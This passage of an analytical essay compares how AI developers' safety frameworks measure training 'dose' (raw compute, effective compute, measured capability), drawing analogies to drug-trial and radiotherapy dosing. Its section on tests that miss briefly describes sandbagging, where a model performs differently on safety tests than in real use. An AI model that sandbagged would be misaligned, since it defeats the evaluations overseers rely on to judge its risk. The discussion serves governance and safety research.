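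The reasons for the two changes are sensible, but the changes work against each other. By the company's informal estimate of 3x a year, six months of post-training enhancements are worth about 1.7x. Combined with a 4x gain in effective compute, that allows a total gain of about 6.9x between one full test and the next, which is more than the old buffer would have covered.

Other details of version 2.0 made effective compute a better measure of dose. Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had gone through comprehensive testing, not with its immediate predecessor. Three successive models that each gained 1.8x would therefore set off the trigger at the third, which would reach 5.8x. The European one-third rule does not add up successive gains in this way. The official in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than 4x if a model had come out just below a threshold.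 Version 2.0 also used effective compute to set a maximum dose. If a model needed stronger security than the company had, Anthropic would pause the pretraining of any other model once it reached "1x or more" of that model's effective compute.

The same document also contains the best numerical argument for correcting the raw count. To define a dangerous acceleration of AI research, Anthropic estimated that the frontier had scaled up by about 35x a year between 2018 and 2024, multiplying 4.2x for raw compute, 2.8x for algorithmic efficiency and the informal 3x for post-training enhancements. At those rates, a developer that counted only raw FLOP would reach a 4x step after nearly 12 months. Including algorithmic efficiency would shorten that to a little under 7 months, and including post-training enhancements as well would shorten it to less than 5.

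The last two figures differ because Anthropic was using effective compute in two senses. The 35x includes post-training, while the footnote on the 4x trigger covers only pretrained models. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, kept this split. Anthropic tested again once "six months' worth" of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. It said it used calendar time because it did not yet have a metric to estimate their impact more precisely, and that combining these gains into one overall metric was ongoing research.

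Time is a poor substitute for effective compute, because six months in which a developer does little post-training count the same as six months in which it finds a much better way to do reinforcement learning. A six-month rule is useful because it guarantees that someone looks at the model twice a year, but it doesn't measure how far the model advanced.

### What happened to the trigger

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has a section on capability assessment, and in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the 4x trigger appears only in the changelog's account of older versions. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal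 model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It does not define "significantly" as a ratio.

The company still uses something like effective compute to measure the speed of progress. One of its thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which it would recognise partly by a doubling of the rate of progress. It defines this doubling in a footnote. If compute increases 3x and algorithmic efficiency improves 3x in an ordinary year, the "effective scaleup" is 9x. Twice that rate would be something like 81x in a year, because two years of gains multiply to 9 × 9.

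Even this threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", according to Anthropic. In April 2026 the company had to clarify that the threshold referred to the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it revised the threshold again, specifying that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were speeding up research but progress was steady or slowing for other reasons.

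The disappearance of the 4x trigger doesn't by itself show that effective compute is a poor measure, because the rewrite had a broader motive. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which the world may end up less safe if one developer pauses while others with weaker protections carry on. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also stopped prescribing fixed lists of controls for future levels of capability. A rule that pauses training at a given multiple fits less well in such a policy, whatever the multiple measures. Still, the reasons recorded in 2024 count against a strict use of the metric. The company could track effective compute, but it couldn't say how many multiples of it separated a given model from a given danger, which it would need to know to set a safety margin in these units.

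### Intervals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. In it, OpenAI said it would evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in thezvi's commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). According to a forum post titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the company would first fine-tune a model for dangerous capabilities and then test it with and without its safety measures.

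The framework unintentionally illustrates why one might prefer effective compute. OpenAI put models that could do AI research fully autonomously in its most serious risk category, and gave as an example a model that finds and validates a 2x improvement in compute efficiency by itself. Applying an improvement of that size to the next training run would raise effective compute by a full testing interval while leaving the raw count of operations unchanged.

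In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed for a wider interval, evaluating models at every 6x in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its early-warning tests were meant to trigger before a model came within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of a Critical Capability Level, the point at which it might pose heightened risk without further protection. Anthropic had made its buffer larger than its interval, but Google made the two the same size, so a model that just missed the warning could be at the critical level by the next test. Read literally, the buffer also allowed for gains from either effective compute or fine-tuning, but not from both at once.

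The table converts the three intervals into loss, using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, and into time, using Anthropic's estimates for raw compute and algorithmic efficiency in 2018–2024.

| Company's early policy | Interval in effective compute | Fall in loss over one interval | Time to cover it at the 2018–2024 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2x | 3.4% | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic | 4x | 6.7% | 6.7 months |
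| Google DeepMind | 6x | 8.6% | 8.7 months |

The three companies chose intervals that differ by a factor of three in effective compute and by more than five months. Nobody had measured how fast danger grows with each doubling of effective compute, so they had no evidence for the right interval. Drug investigators are sometimes in much the same position, but they have animal studies to start from, and they publish the toxicities they find at each dose. The companies also had no common baseline, so a 4x step at one was not necessarily a 4x step at another.

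Google and OpenAI have since moved their emphasis to what models can do. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework used alert thresholds, which flag a model for assessment. According to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds an earlier step called Tracked Capability Levels, at which the company begins a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes "scalable evaluations" and Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold that poses risks.

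GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the rewrite, lists the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the rules that drew on voluntary frameworks of this kind. All three laws still count raw FLOP.

### Biologically effective dose

Radiotherapy has a counterpart to this correction. The physical dose is the energy that tissue absorbs, in grays (Gy), and doctors usually divide it into daily portions called fractions. Cells repair some of the damage between sessions, so a few large fractions harm them more than many small ones with the same total dose.

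Radiobiologists commonly describe this with the linear-quadratic model. A fraction of d grays kills cells in an amount (on a logarithmic scale) of αd + βd², where α and β depend on the tissue. Over n fractions the effect is n(αd + βd²). Dividing by α gives a quantity in grays, the biologically effective dose:

$$\text{BED} = n \times d \times \left(1 + \frac{d}{\alpha/\beta}\right)$$

The first part, n × d, is the total physical dose. The bracket converts it into the dose that would do the same damage if doctors gave it in a very large number of tiny fractions. Those tiny fractions correspond to the reference method in effective compute, and the bracket corresponds to relative efficiency.

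The ratio α/β, also in grays, indicates how sensitive a tissue is to fraction size. Conventional values are about 10 for many tumours and about 3 for healthy tissue that shows damage late, such as the spinal cord. These values let us compare 30 fractions of 2 Gy with 20 fractions of 2.75 Gy.

| Schedule | Physical dose | BED at α/β = 10 | BED at α/β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 2 Gy | 60 Gy | 72 Gy | 100 Gy |
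| 20 × 2.75 Gy | 55 Gy | 70.1 Gy | 105.4 Gy |

The longer schedule delivers a slightly larger dose to the tumour but a dose about 5% smaller to the healthy tissue. The ranking reverses at an α/β of 6.25, where both schedules come to 79.2 Gy. Which schedule gives the higher dose therefore depends on the tissue.

Effective compute has the same difficulty if a better training method helps more with some tasks than with others. Suppose a developer uses 1.5 times the FLOP and a new method that is four times as efficient for learning to code but no better for biology. Effective compute then rises 6x for coding and 1.5x for biology. If the developer averages the two with equal weight on a logarithmic scale, the result is 3x, which doesn't reach a 4x trigger even though the increase for coding exceeds it. Anthropic's plan for a weighted mix of datasets had this weakness. Anthropic may well have seen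 it, since it reserved the right to try other methods. OpenAI took more care over this in its beta framework. It noted that abilities in different domains need not improve at the same rate, and it tied its commitments to an increase in any one risk category rather than all of them together.

Radiotherapists deal with the problem by calculating the biologically effective dose separately for the tumour and for each organ at risk. A developer could likewise keep one figure for coding, another for biology and so on, and test whenever any of them passed the trigger. But it would need a conversion factor for each domain, and these are easier to get in radiotherapy. The treatment plan gives the number and size of the fractions, and doctors already have estimates of α/β from earlier patients and experiments. A developer has to estimate a new method's efficiency in each domain every time the method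 changes.

### How well it works as a dose

Effective compute is meant to meet the requirement of constant meaning, and within one company it does so better than raw FLOP. The company can compare a new model with the last one it tested and get a ratio that accounts for improvements in method. Long chains of these comparisons are less reliable because errors compound. If each ratio were 20% too high, six successive steps would overstate the total by a factor of about three. This matters little for a testing trigger, which needs only the latest ratio, but it would distort a plot of harm against total effective compute over several generations of models. Whether researchers can estimate the efficiency factor to within 20% is a separate measurement question.

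The requirement that more of the dose never gives less effect looks easy to meet, because developers calculate effective compute from performance on the reference tasks. A model with more effective compute therefore does better on those tasks by definition. Anthropic made this nearly explicit when it defined "notably more capable" as doing better on automated tests by the equivalent of 4x in effective compute. It is as if doctors measured how far a drug had lowered a patient's blood pressure, then recorded the dose of a standard drug that would have done the same. The recorded dose could help them study the drug's effect on other organs, but using it as evidence that blood pressure responds to dose would be circular. For a developer, the informative relationship is between effective compute measured on one set of tasks, such as predicting text, and abilities that the measure did not use.

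For comparing equal ratios, effective compute has the same strengths and weaknesses as raw compute, because a 2x step in either is by definition the same improvement when the method stays fixed. Anthropic's allowance for smaller steps near a threshold suggests it didn't expect equal ratios to carry equal risk.

Effective compute captures more of the dose than raw FLOP because it also counts improvements in pretraining architectures, data and optimisation. It still leaves out reinforcement learning, reasoning at run time and the scaffolds that people build after release, at least as Anthropic defined it from 2024. One could extend the definition to cover these by estimating how much extra pretraining would have produced the same gain, as the informal estimate of 3x a year for post-training enhancements does. Such compute-equivalent gains vary a good deal between techniques, and some arrive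 after the developer has finished training and can no longer control the dose.

A developer can fix the dose in advance if it counts raw compute, but not if it counts effective compute, because it has to forecast the efficiency from small models. If it plans a 4.5x step by raising FLOP 1.5x with a method it believes to be three times as efficient, and the method turns out to be four times as efficient at full scale, the step is 6x. The developer can reduce the risk by watching the model's loss during the run and pausing when it reaches the planned level, as Anthropic promised to do in its 1x rule. Doctors do something similar when they give a drug by slow infusion and stop at a target concentration in the blood. Anthropic noted in 2023 that such readings are limited because performance may not scale linearly with compute in the middle of training and because a half-trained model has not yet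 been through all its fine-tuning. It hoped that fine-tuning the unfinished model for the tests, together with the 6x buffer, would make up for both.

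## The case for measuring what the system can do instead

Neither raw compute nor effective compute, as Anthropic defined it, covers what users add to a model after release. If much of a system's strength comes from longer reasoning, extra software or data that the developer never had, no number from the training stage can serve as the dose, and an experimenter would do better to measure what the whole system can do. Most of this argument comes from researchers who write about regulation and do not go quite that far. Developers have also moved toward measuring capabilities, however, and Anthropic dropped its 4x trigger as part of that shift.

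### Strength that a user adds at run time

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) asks what would happen to AI regulation if companies put most of their extra compute into running models. It starts from press reports that leading companies were getting only modest gains from pretraining runs much larger than GPT-4's. Meanwhile, OpenAI had announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a chart showing that its score on a hard mathematics test rose with the compute it used on each problem.

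Earlier studies of the trade-off suggested that ten times more run-time compute on a task often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining compute. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb, in orders of magnitude (OOMs):

$$\text{Effective OOMs} = \text{OOMs of pretraining} + 0.7 \times \text{OOMs of run-time compute}$$

In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times its usual run-time compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The rule gives slightly less, 10^26.8. The range he cites gives 10^26 to 10^28, so recording this system's dose as 10^24 would understate it by two to four orders of magnitude.

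The gain from extra run-time compute also depends on the task. Ord expects it to be largest where someone can check the answer objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming, and where people need a long time to think. A user can apply a thousand times the normal run-time compute to one hard proof and the normal amount to everything else, but a developer can't vary pretraining compute by task. The same weights can therefore be more capable on one request than on another. Ord thought this would make it hard to include run-time compute in a legal threshold, because current rules aim to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects".

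He also said that many techniques for using more run-time compute reached a plateau, and that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it. But the level at which the techniques reached a plateau was rising quickly. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

### Gains that do not come from the model

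Run-time compute is one of three "non-model gains" that Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and GovAI distinguish in *Position* (2026). The term covers improvements that come from neither pretraining nor standard post-training.

| Gain | Source | Example | Prospects for forecasting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More compute when the model runs | Longer reasoning, or many attempts at one problem | Promising, because researchers are finding scaling laws |
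| Systems gain | Tools, prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning for a narrow use | An agent that searches code for security flaws | Harder to extrapolate, though researchers can measure particular enhancements |
| Asset gain | Data, expertise or hardware that the developer lacks | Classified information about software flaws | Poor, since even the present gain is hard to estimate |

Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger, is an example of a systems gain. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Outsiders have built similar systems. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a hacking campaign. Scaffolds cost little compared with pretraining, and anyone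 can copy one once the method is public. Most add nothing that matters for safety, which makes the few that do harder to spot.

Asset gain is the hardest for a tester to measure, because the tester by definition does not have the asset. The gain could be large. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

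Because of these gains, Goemans and colleagues think the most a model could ever do is increasingly hard to determine. They report that developers are turning to a different question: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" The answer for a criminal group with $50,000 and a month would differ from the answer for an intelligence agency with $50 million, a year and a private collection of software flaws, even if both had the same weights. To answer the question for a given actor, testers have to set a budget, a time limit and a set of tools, then either spend that much themselves or extrapolate from a smaller effort. Goemans and colleagues concede that developers may still fail to anticipate everything that users will get out of a model.

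They also consider the objection that the base model still limits what a scaffold or longer reasoning can achieve. Many of the striking demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can do dangerous things as cheap systems improve, even if the most capable systems remain at the frontier, and that controls on models should be supplemented rather than replaced. This is a good reply about misuse, but it is weaker as an argument against using training compute as the dose, because a company that scales up in stages is working at the frontier, where by their own account the base model may still be the main constraint.

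### A small dose that wasn't small

In March 2006, a drug dose that looked tiny in milligrams caused a disaster at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells by binding to CD28, a receptor on their surface. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks, and the volunteers got 0.1 mg/kg, 500 times less. All six fell ill within minutes as their T cells released a flood of cytokines, the immune system's signalling proteins, and they went into intensive care with multi-organ failure (Attarwala 2010, *TGN1412*). The staff had left so little time between infusions that the first volunteer was already reacting when the last one got the drug.

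The regulator found no fault in the drug's manufacture. An expert group under Gordon Duff then calculated that the starting dose would have occupied between 86% and 91% of the volunteers' CD28 receptors. A later laboratory method gave a lower range, about 45% to 80%, but even that is far too high for an antibody that switches a receptor on. Researchers typically keep occupancy at the first dose of such antibodies well below 10%, according to *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma*. The antibody was much more potent in people than in monkeys, possibly because of a subtle difference in the receptor, so a 500-fold safety margin measured in milligrams gave no protection.

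Duff's group recommended more conservative dosing, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*, and European regulators issued a guideline for high-risk products in 2007. Investigators now often start trials of such products at the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the smallest exposure likely to have any effect in humans. They estimate it partly from how the drug binds to and affects human cells in the laboratory. Under the European Medicines Agency's 2017 revision, investigators choose between the MABEL, the pharmacologically active dose and the highest harmless dose in animals, based on how uncertain they are about the target and the animal model. American guidance also recommends the MABEL for highly active immunotherapies, according to *Translational PK/PD and the first-in-human dose selection of a PD1/IL15*.

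The choice can change the starting dose a thousandfold. The researchers developing the glioma antibody, a treatment for brain tumours, predicted an effective dose of 0.6 mg/kg from their animal data. Dividing by a conventional safety factor of 10 would have given a starting dose of 0.06 mg/kg. Their MABEL dose was 1,040 times lower than that, about 58 billionths of a gram per kilogram, and they expected it to occupy 0.17% of the target receptors.

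TGN1412 is a good precedent for distrusting a count of inputs when their potency is unknown. An AI developer that trains a model with 20% more compute and a much better reinforcement learning method may likewise think it has taken a small step. But investigators who use the MABEL still specify the dose in milligrams. They can predict the drug's effect before anyone receives it by testing human cells in a dish, and they choose the dose accordingly.

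### Capability as a response

The main objection is that capability is the response to a dose, not the dose itself. A developer can decide to use 10^26 FLOP in a training run but can't decide in advance that the model will be 20% better at biology, so a committee asked to approve the next capability level wouldn't know exactly what it was approving.

OpenAI's 2025 framework shows how late a developer may learn what it has built. The framework gives two signs that AI can fully automate AI research. The leading indicator is a research agent with superhuman ability. The lagging indicator is an AI-driven advance as large as the one from o1 to o3, made five times as fast as equivalent progress in 2024, for example in four weeks, at a pace sustainable for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have gone through about three model generations before it could confirm the lagging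 indicator.

The objection that capability tests come too late matters less if the patient is the public. Exposure then begins when the company releases the model, so tests before release work like a potency check on a batch of medicine, and the company can still decide not to ship it. But these tests miss gains that users add after release, which are the reason for measuring capability. They also come too late for a model that is dangerous to have at all. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its highest threshold, whether or not it plans to release them. Capability tests therefore come early enough for a model that is safe to build but might be unsafe to release, provided that users can't add much to it.

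One reply is to test the model during training. The developer saves copies of it at intervals, called checkpoints, tests each one, and stops when the score reaches a preset limit. This controls capability indirectly, in many small steps, and the model can overshoot the limit only by what it learns between two tests. But a half-trained model, as Anthropic acknowledged, has not been through all its fine-tuning. It also has no scaffold, so the tests miss many of the gains that a compute count misses, unless the developer fine-tunes each checkpoint and gives it a scaffold, which takes considerable time.

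A second reply is to forecast capability before the run. Goemans and colleagues want companies to invest in this, but they write that it is currently difficult to base safety decisions on forecasts. Even a good forecast would need a measure of inputs, because the forecaster has to predict capability from something, such as the planned training compute, the method and the run-time budget. Those inputs would then be the dose, and capability would be the predicted effect.

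### Steering by the concentration in the blood

Cancer researchers have tried a middle course, pharmacologically guided dose escalation, in which they choose the next dose partly by measuring how much of the drug reached patients' blood. Newell (1990) explains why in *Phase I clinical studies with cytotoxic drugs*. Investigators usually started at a tenth of the dose that kills 10% of mice (the LD10), because the tolerable human dose was generally between a tenth of the LD10 and ten times it. When a drug's tolerable dose was near the top of that range, many patients received doses too small to help them.

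In 1986, Collins and co-workers at the US National Cancer Institute found that, for some drugs, mice and people tolerate different doses mostly because their bodies handle the drug differently. They compared total exposure, measured as the area under the curve (AUC) of drug concentration in the blood over time. For the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin, the tolerable human dose was 5 times the mouse LD10 (the dose that kills 10% of mice), but it produced 0.8 times the exposure seen in mice.

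This suggested using the mouse exposure as a target. The investigators give the starting dose, measure the AUC, and take large steps if it is far below the target and small ones if it is close. One version doubles the dose until the AUC reaches 40% of the target. The other sets the size of the first step by a formula:

$$\text{First step} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{AUC at the mouse LD10}}{\text{AUC at the human starting dose}}}$$

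If the starting AUC is a sixteenth of the target, the first version doubles the dose three times and reaches 50% of the target. The second multiplies the dose by four in one step and reaches 25%. Both then continue with the smaller Fibonacci steps and require exposure to rise in proportion to dose.

Newell lists several practical difficulties with the method. For two drugs, the blood test was not sensitive enough to detect the starting dose. For a third, exposure varied threefold between patients on the same dose, and for a fourth, people and animals processed the drug too differently. Few investigators adopted the method. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) found that only one of 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs used it.

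A recent trial goes further and increases exposure itself. In *Accuracy of Real-Time PK-Guided Melphalan Dosing in Achieving Target Exposure*, Kim, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the chemotherapy drug melphalan to 20 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Doctors normally set the dose by body surface area, but earlier studies found that this could produce up to fivefold differences in exposure. In this trial, each patient received a standard first dose and gave seven blood samples. A laboratory worked out how fast the patient's body cleared the drug, and the doctors adjusted the second dose two days later.

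Exposure equals dose divided by clearance, so a patient who gets 200 mg and clears 25 litres of blood plasma an hour has an exposure of 8 mg·h/L. To reach a total of 13.5, the patient needs another 5.5, which takes 5.5 × 25, or about 138 mg. Nineteen of the 20 patients ended within 10% of their target. The investigators plan to raise the target through seven more levels, while separately recording toxic effects such as severe mouth inflammation and a rapid heartbeat.

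The melphalan trial shows that a measured quantity can serve as the dose even though nobody can set it directly. This works because the investigators can adjust the milligrams, have a quick and sensitive measurement, and know how the two are related. A developer that paused a training run to test the model and then calculated how much further to train would have to meet the same three requirements. Training loss comes closer to meeting them than dangerous capabilities do. The comparison fails altogether after release, because a developer can't test what every customer builds the way a doctor can take blood from every patient.

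### Thresholds in use, and tests that miss

Developers already use capability to decide when to add safeguards or stop development. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In biology, for example, a model is "High" if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and it committed to halting further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

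OpenAI said it increasingly relies on frequent, scalable tests partly because advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which is close to Ord's argument. But the two levels are more like the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity than like doses. The company specifies in advance which result will make it stop, and the scheme doesn't specify the size of the next training run.

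The scheme depends on tests that find what a model can do, and tests can fall short in two ways. The more common is insufficient elicitation. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, and Goemans and colleagues warn that a developer may not find the best scaffold before release. The other is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than in real use. OpenAI lists sandbagging as an area for research, and plans to find a way of testing that overcomes it or else assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

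Both errors normally make the system look weaker than it is. A mistake in counting FLOP can make the recorded dose too high or too low, but poor elicitation makes it too low, and a developer that relies on that figure will take the next step too soon. The insensitive blood tests that Newell describes caused a similar problem, but those investigators knew they had no reading. A tester whose model fails a task has a score of zero and may not know that a better prompt would have raised it. Goemans and colleagues propose that companies keep watching public forums and leaderboards after release and retest their models when someone finds a better technique, which would make every test result provisional.

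### Recording several quantities

Developers can measure both inputs and results. In *The Inference Gap*, a presentation at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies declare the largest run-time budget a user can set for one call to a model, test dangerous capabilities at that maximum, and log the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. He thinks regulators could add these measures to the technical annexes of Europe's code of practice without waiting for a research breakthrough. But he points out that an agent can make hundreds of calls for one task, so its total could be hundreds of times the declared budget. The provider of a model with public weights can describe the budget but can't control it.

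A fuller record would list the test score alongside training compute, the scaffold and the run-time budget for the whole task. But when several quantities describe the dose, it isn't always clear which of two systems has had the larger one. The table converts three hypothetical systems into equivalent pretraining compute, using Ord's rule with the low, middle and high exchange rates.

| System | Training FLOP | Run-time compute | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.7 | Rate 1.0 |
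|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^25 | 1x | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| B | 10^25 | 100x | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | 1x | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |

B and C are both a step up from A. Whether C is a step up from B depends on the exchange rate, which varies with the task. The developer can avoid this question by raising one quantity at a time and holding the others fixed, which is good experimental practice anyway. Scaffolds have no natural unit, so the record could only name the version used. Testing also takes much more work, since three budgets and three scaffolds make nine conditions for every model in every area of danger.

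### What capability can and cannot do as a dose

Measured capability captures more of the exposure than either compute count, but it still misses the effect of assets that testers lack and, if developers build models that keep learning, anything a model learns after release. It also misses how many copies of a model can run. Ord notes that if a company reaches a given ability by using 100 times more compute at run time instead of through pretraining, the same chips can serve only 1% as many copies. The two systems would get the same score but have very different effects on the world in their first week.

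Capability has a fairly constant meaning when developers describe it by real effects. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, for example, stays the same however the company trains its models. Scores on particular tests are less stable, because better elicitation raises the score of an unchanged model. To compare this year's model with last year's, a developer has to retest the old one with the new techniques.

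It is an open question whether more capability always means more harm. The question makes sense only if the developer records harm separately from capability, for instance by tracking how often safeguards fail or how often the system does things its operators have forbidden. A more competent system might make fewer blunders but be more useful to an attacker, so harm would fall on one measure and rise on the other.

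Capability is hard to control in advance, even with tests at checkpoints, and its greatest weakness as a measure of dose is that it has no equal steps. A model that goes from 40% to 80% on a test has not necessarily become twice as able, and OpenAI defines no distance between its High and Critical thresholds. Only its threshold for automated research includes a ratio, the fivefold speed-up. A protocol could require a developer to stop at High, but not to make the next step half as large as the last.

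## Whether a fixed step in compute gives a predictable step in capability

A developer that plans to quadruple its compute would like to know beforehand which dangerous abilities the larger model might have. It can predict the loss well from the scaling law, but the danger comes from specific abilities, such as breaking into a network, and scores on tasks like that rise much less evenly than the loss falls. Switching from raw to effective compute does not remove the problem, because the developer still has to know how a given increase will change what the model can do.

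### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better, and they called such abilities emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the examples. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a test that finds none at one level of compute gives little evidence about the next level.

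Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. The score is p to the power 10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden gain although p rose evenly. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth curves with continuous measures but allowed that some real discontinuities might exist.

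Capability can improve suddenly even when it is scored on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy and two continuous measures. All three measures improved sharply once the pretraining loss fell below a certain point. A developer could watch for such a threshold during training, but would first have to know where it lies for each dangerous ability, and the surest way to find out is to train a model past it.

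Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that how closely a model's performance follows its training compute depends on how its answers are scored. They tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured the correlation between score and compute for each question. On a benchmark of science questions, the probability that a model assigned to the right answer, out of everything it might have written, had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That figure fell to 40% when they used only the right answer's share of the probability assigned to the listed options, and fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

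To predict a model's score, a developer has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right one. Suppose a small model gives 2% probability to the right answer and 1% to a wrong one, and a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has doubled its probability on the right answer but now gets the question wrong. Using the Brier score, a continuous measure that includes the wrong answers, did not restore predictability.

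Chance differences between training runs also make progress irregular. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained a single model at each size might have seen a sudden jump or a smooth climb, depending on the seed. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

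Resetting the last layers of Qwen2.5 models 80 times and training them further gave a similar result in language models. The 0.5-billion-parameter version's scores split into two groups on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the multiple-choice format every time. Nobody has repeated this at the frontier, where training runs are too expensive to do twice, so a developer has the equivalent of one patient at each dose level. If 30% of training runs at some scale would produce a given ability, a developer that trains one model has a 70% chance of missing it. The ability could then appear in the next run after a very small increase in compute.

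### Fitting scores to compute

Work since 2025 has focused less on whether jumps are real and more on how far ahead a fitted curve can predict. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a simple law from training FLOP to benchmark accuracy and concludes that accuracy scales predictably. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests this kind of forecast by fitting a curve to models trained with less compute and comparing the prediction with the result for the model trained with the most. On the benchmark it used, forecasts were useful if the lower-compute models came within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, and unreliable otherwise.

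A 4x increase is 0.6 of an order of magnitude, well inside that range. But the curve predicts the logarithm of the pass rate, so it can't be fitted to tasks that none of the smaller models ever pass, which are the tasks a safety team cares most about.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) plotted 19 models' scores on a reasoning test against their training compute and found that scores stayed near zero up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then rose sharply. (That figure looks about ten times too high. The model just past the jump has 14 billion parameters, and by the 6ND rule it would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens.) A regression on the weaker models predicted the stronger models' performance on every intermediate reasoning step and failed only on the last, which was simple division. The suggested explanation is that errors accumulate over the steps. A tester could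 have anticipated the ability from scores on the intermediate steps, but not from final answers alone.

These fits also work best when the training method stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training produced large differences between models with similar FLOP. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to predicting the best models than to predicting average ones.

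For longer tasks, the usual yardstick is the time horizon of METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, fitted it to training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a method but differ in size. They had 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude. For Qwen they inferred the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they ran METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does. A power law fitted well:

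$$H \propto C^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.45$$

Here H is the time horizon and C is the compute. A single value of γ for all model families and benchmarks explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after the researchers corrected for the Llama models all being trained on the same amount of text regardless of size. The curve flattened somewhat at its upper end. The researchers treat a better algorithm as a multiplier on C, so the exponent also applies to effective compute.

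An informal forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, had earlier compared METR's horizons with public estimates of training compute, without separating compute from better methods. The fit was looser, with an R² of 0.73, and release date predicted the horizon better than compute did. The estimates imply the following growth in the time horizon:

| Models in the fit | Growth for 10x compute | Growth for 4x compute |
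|---|---|---|
| METR's models with known compute | 4.9x | 2.6x |
| Four GPT models only | 3.2x | 2.0x |
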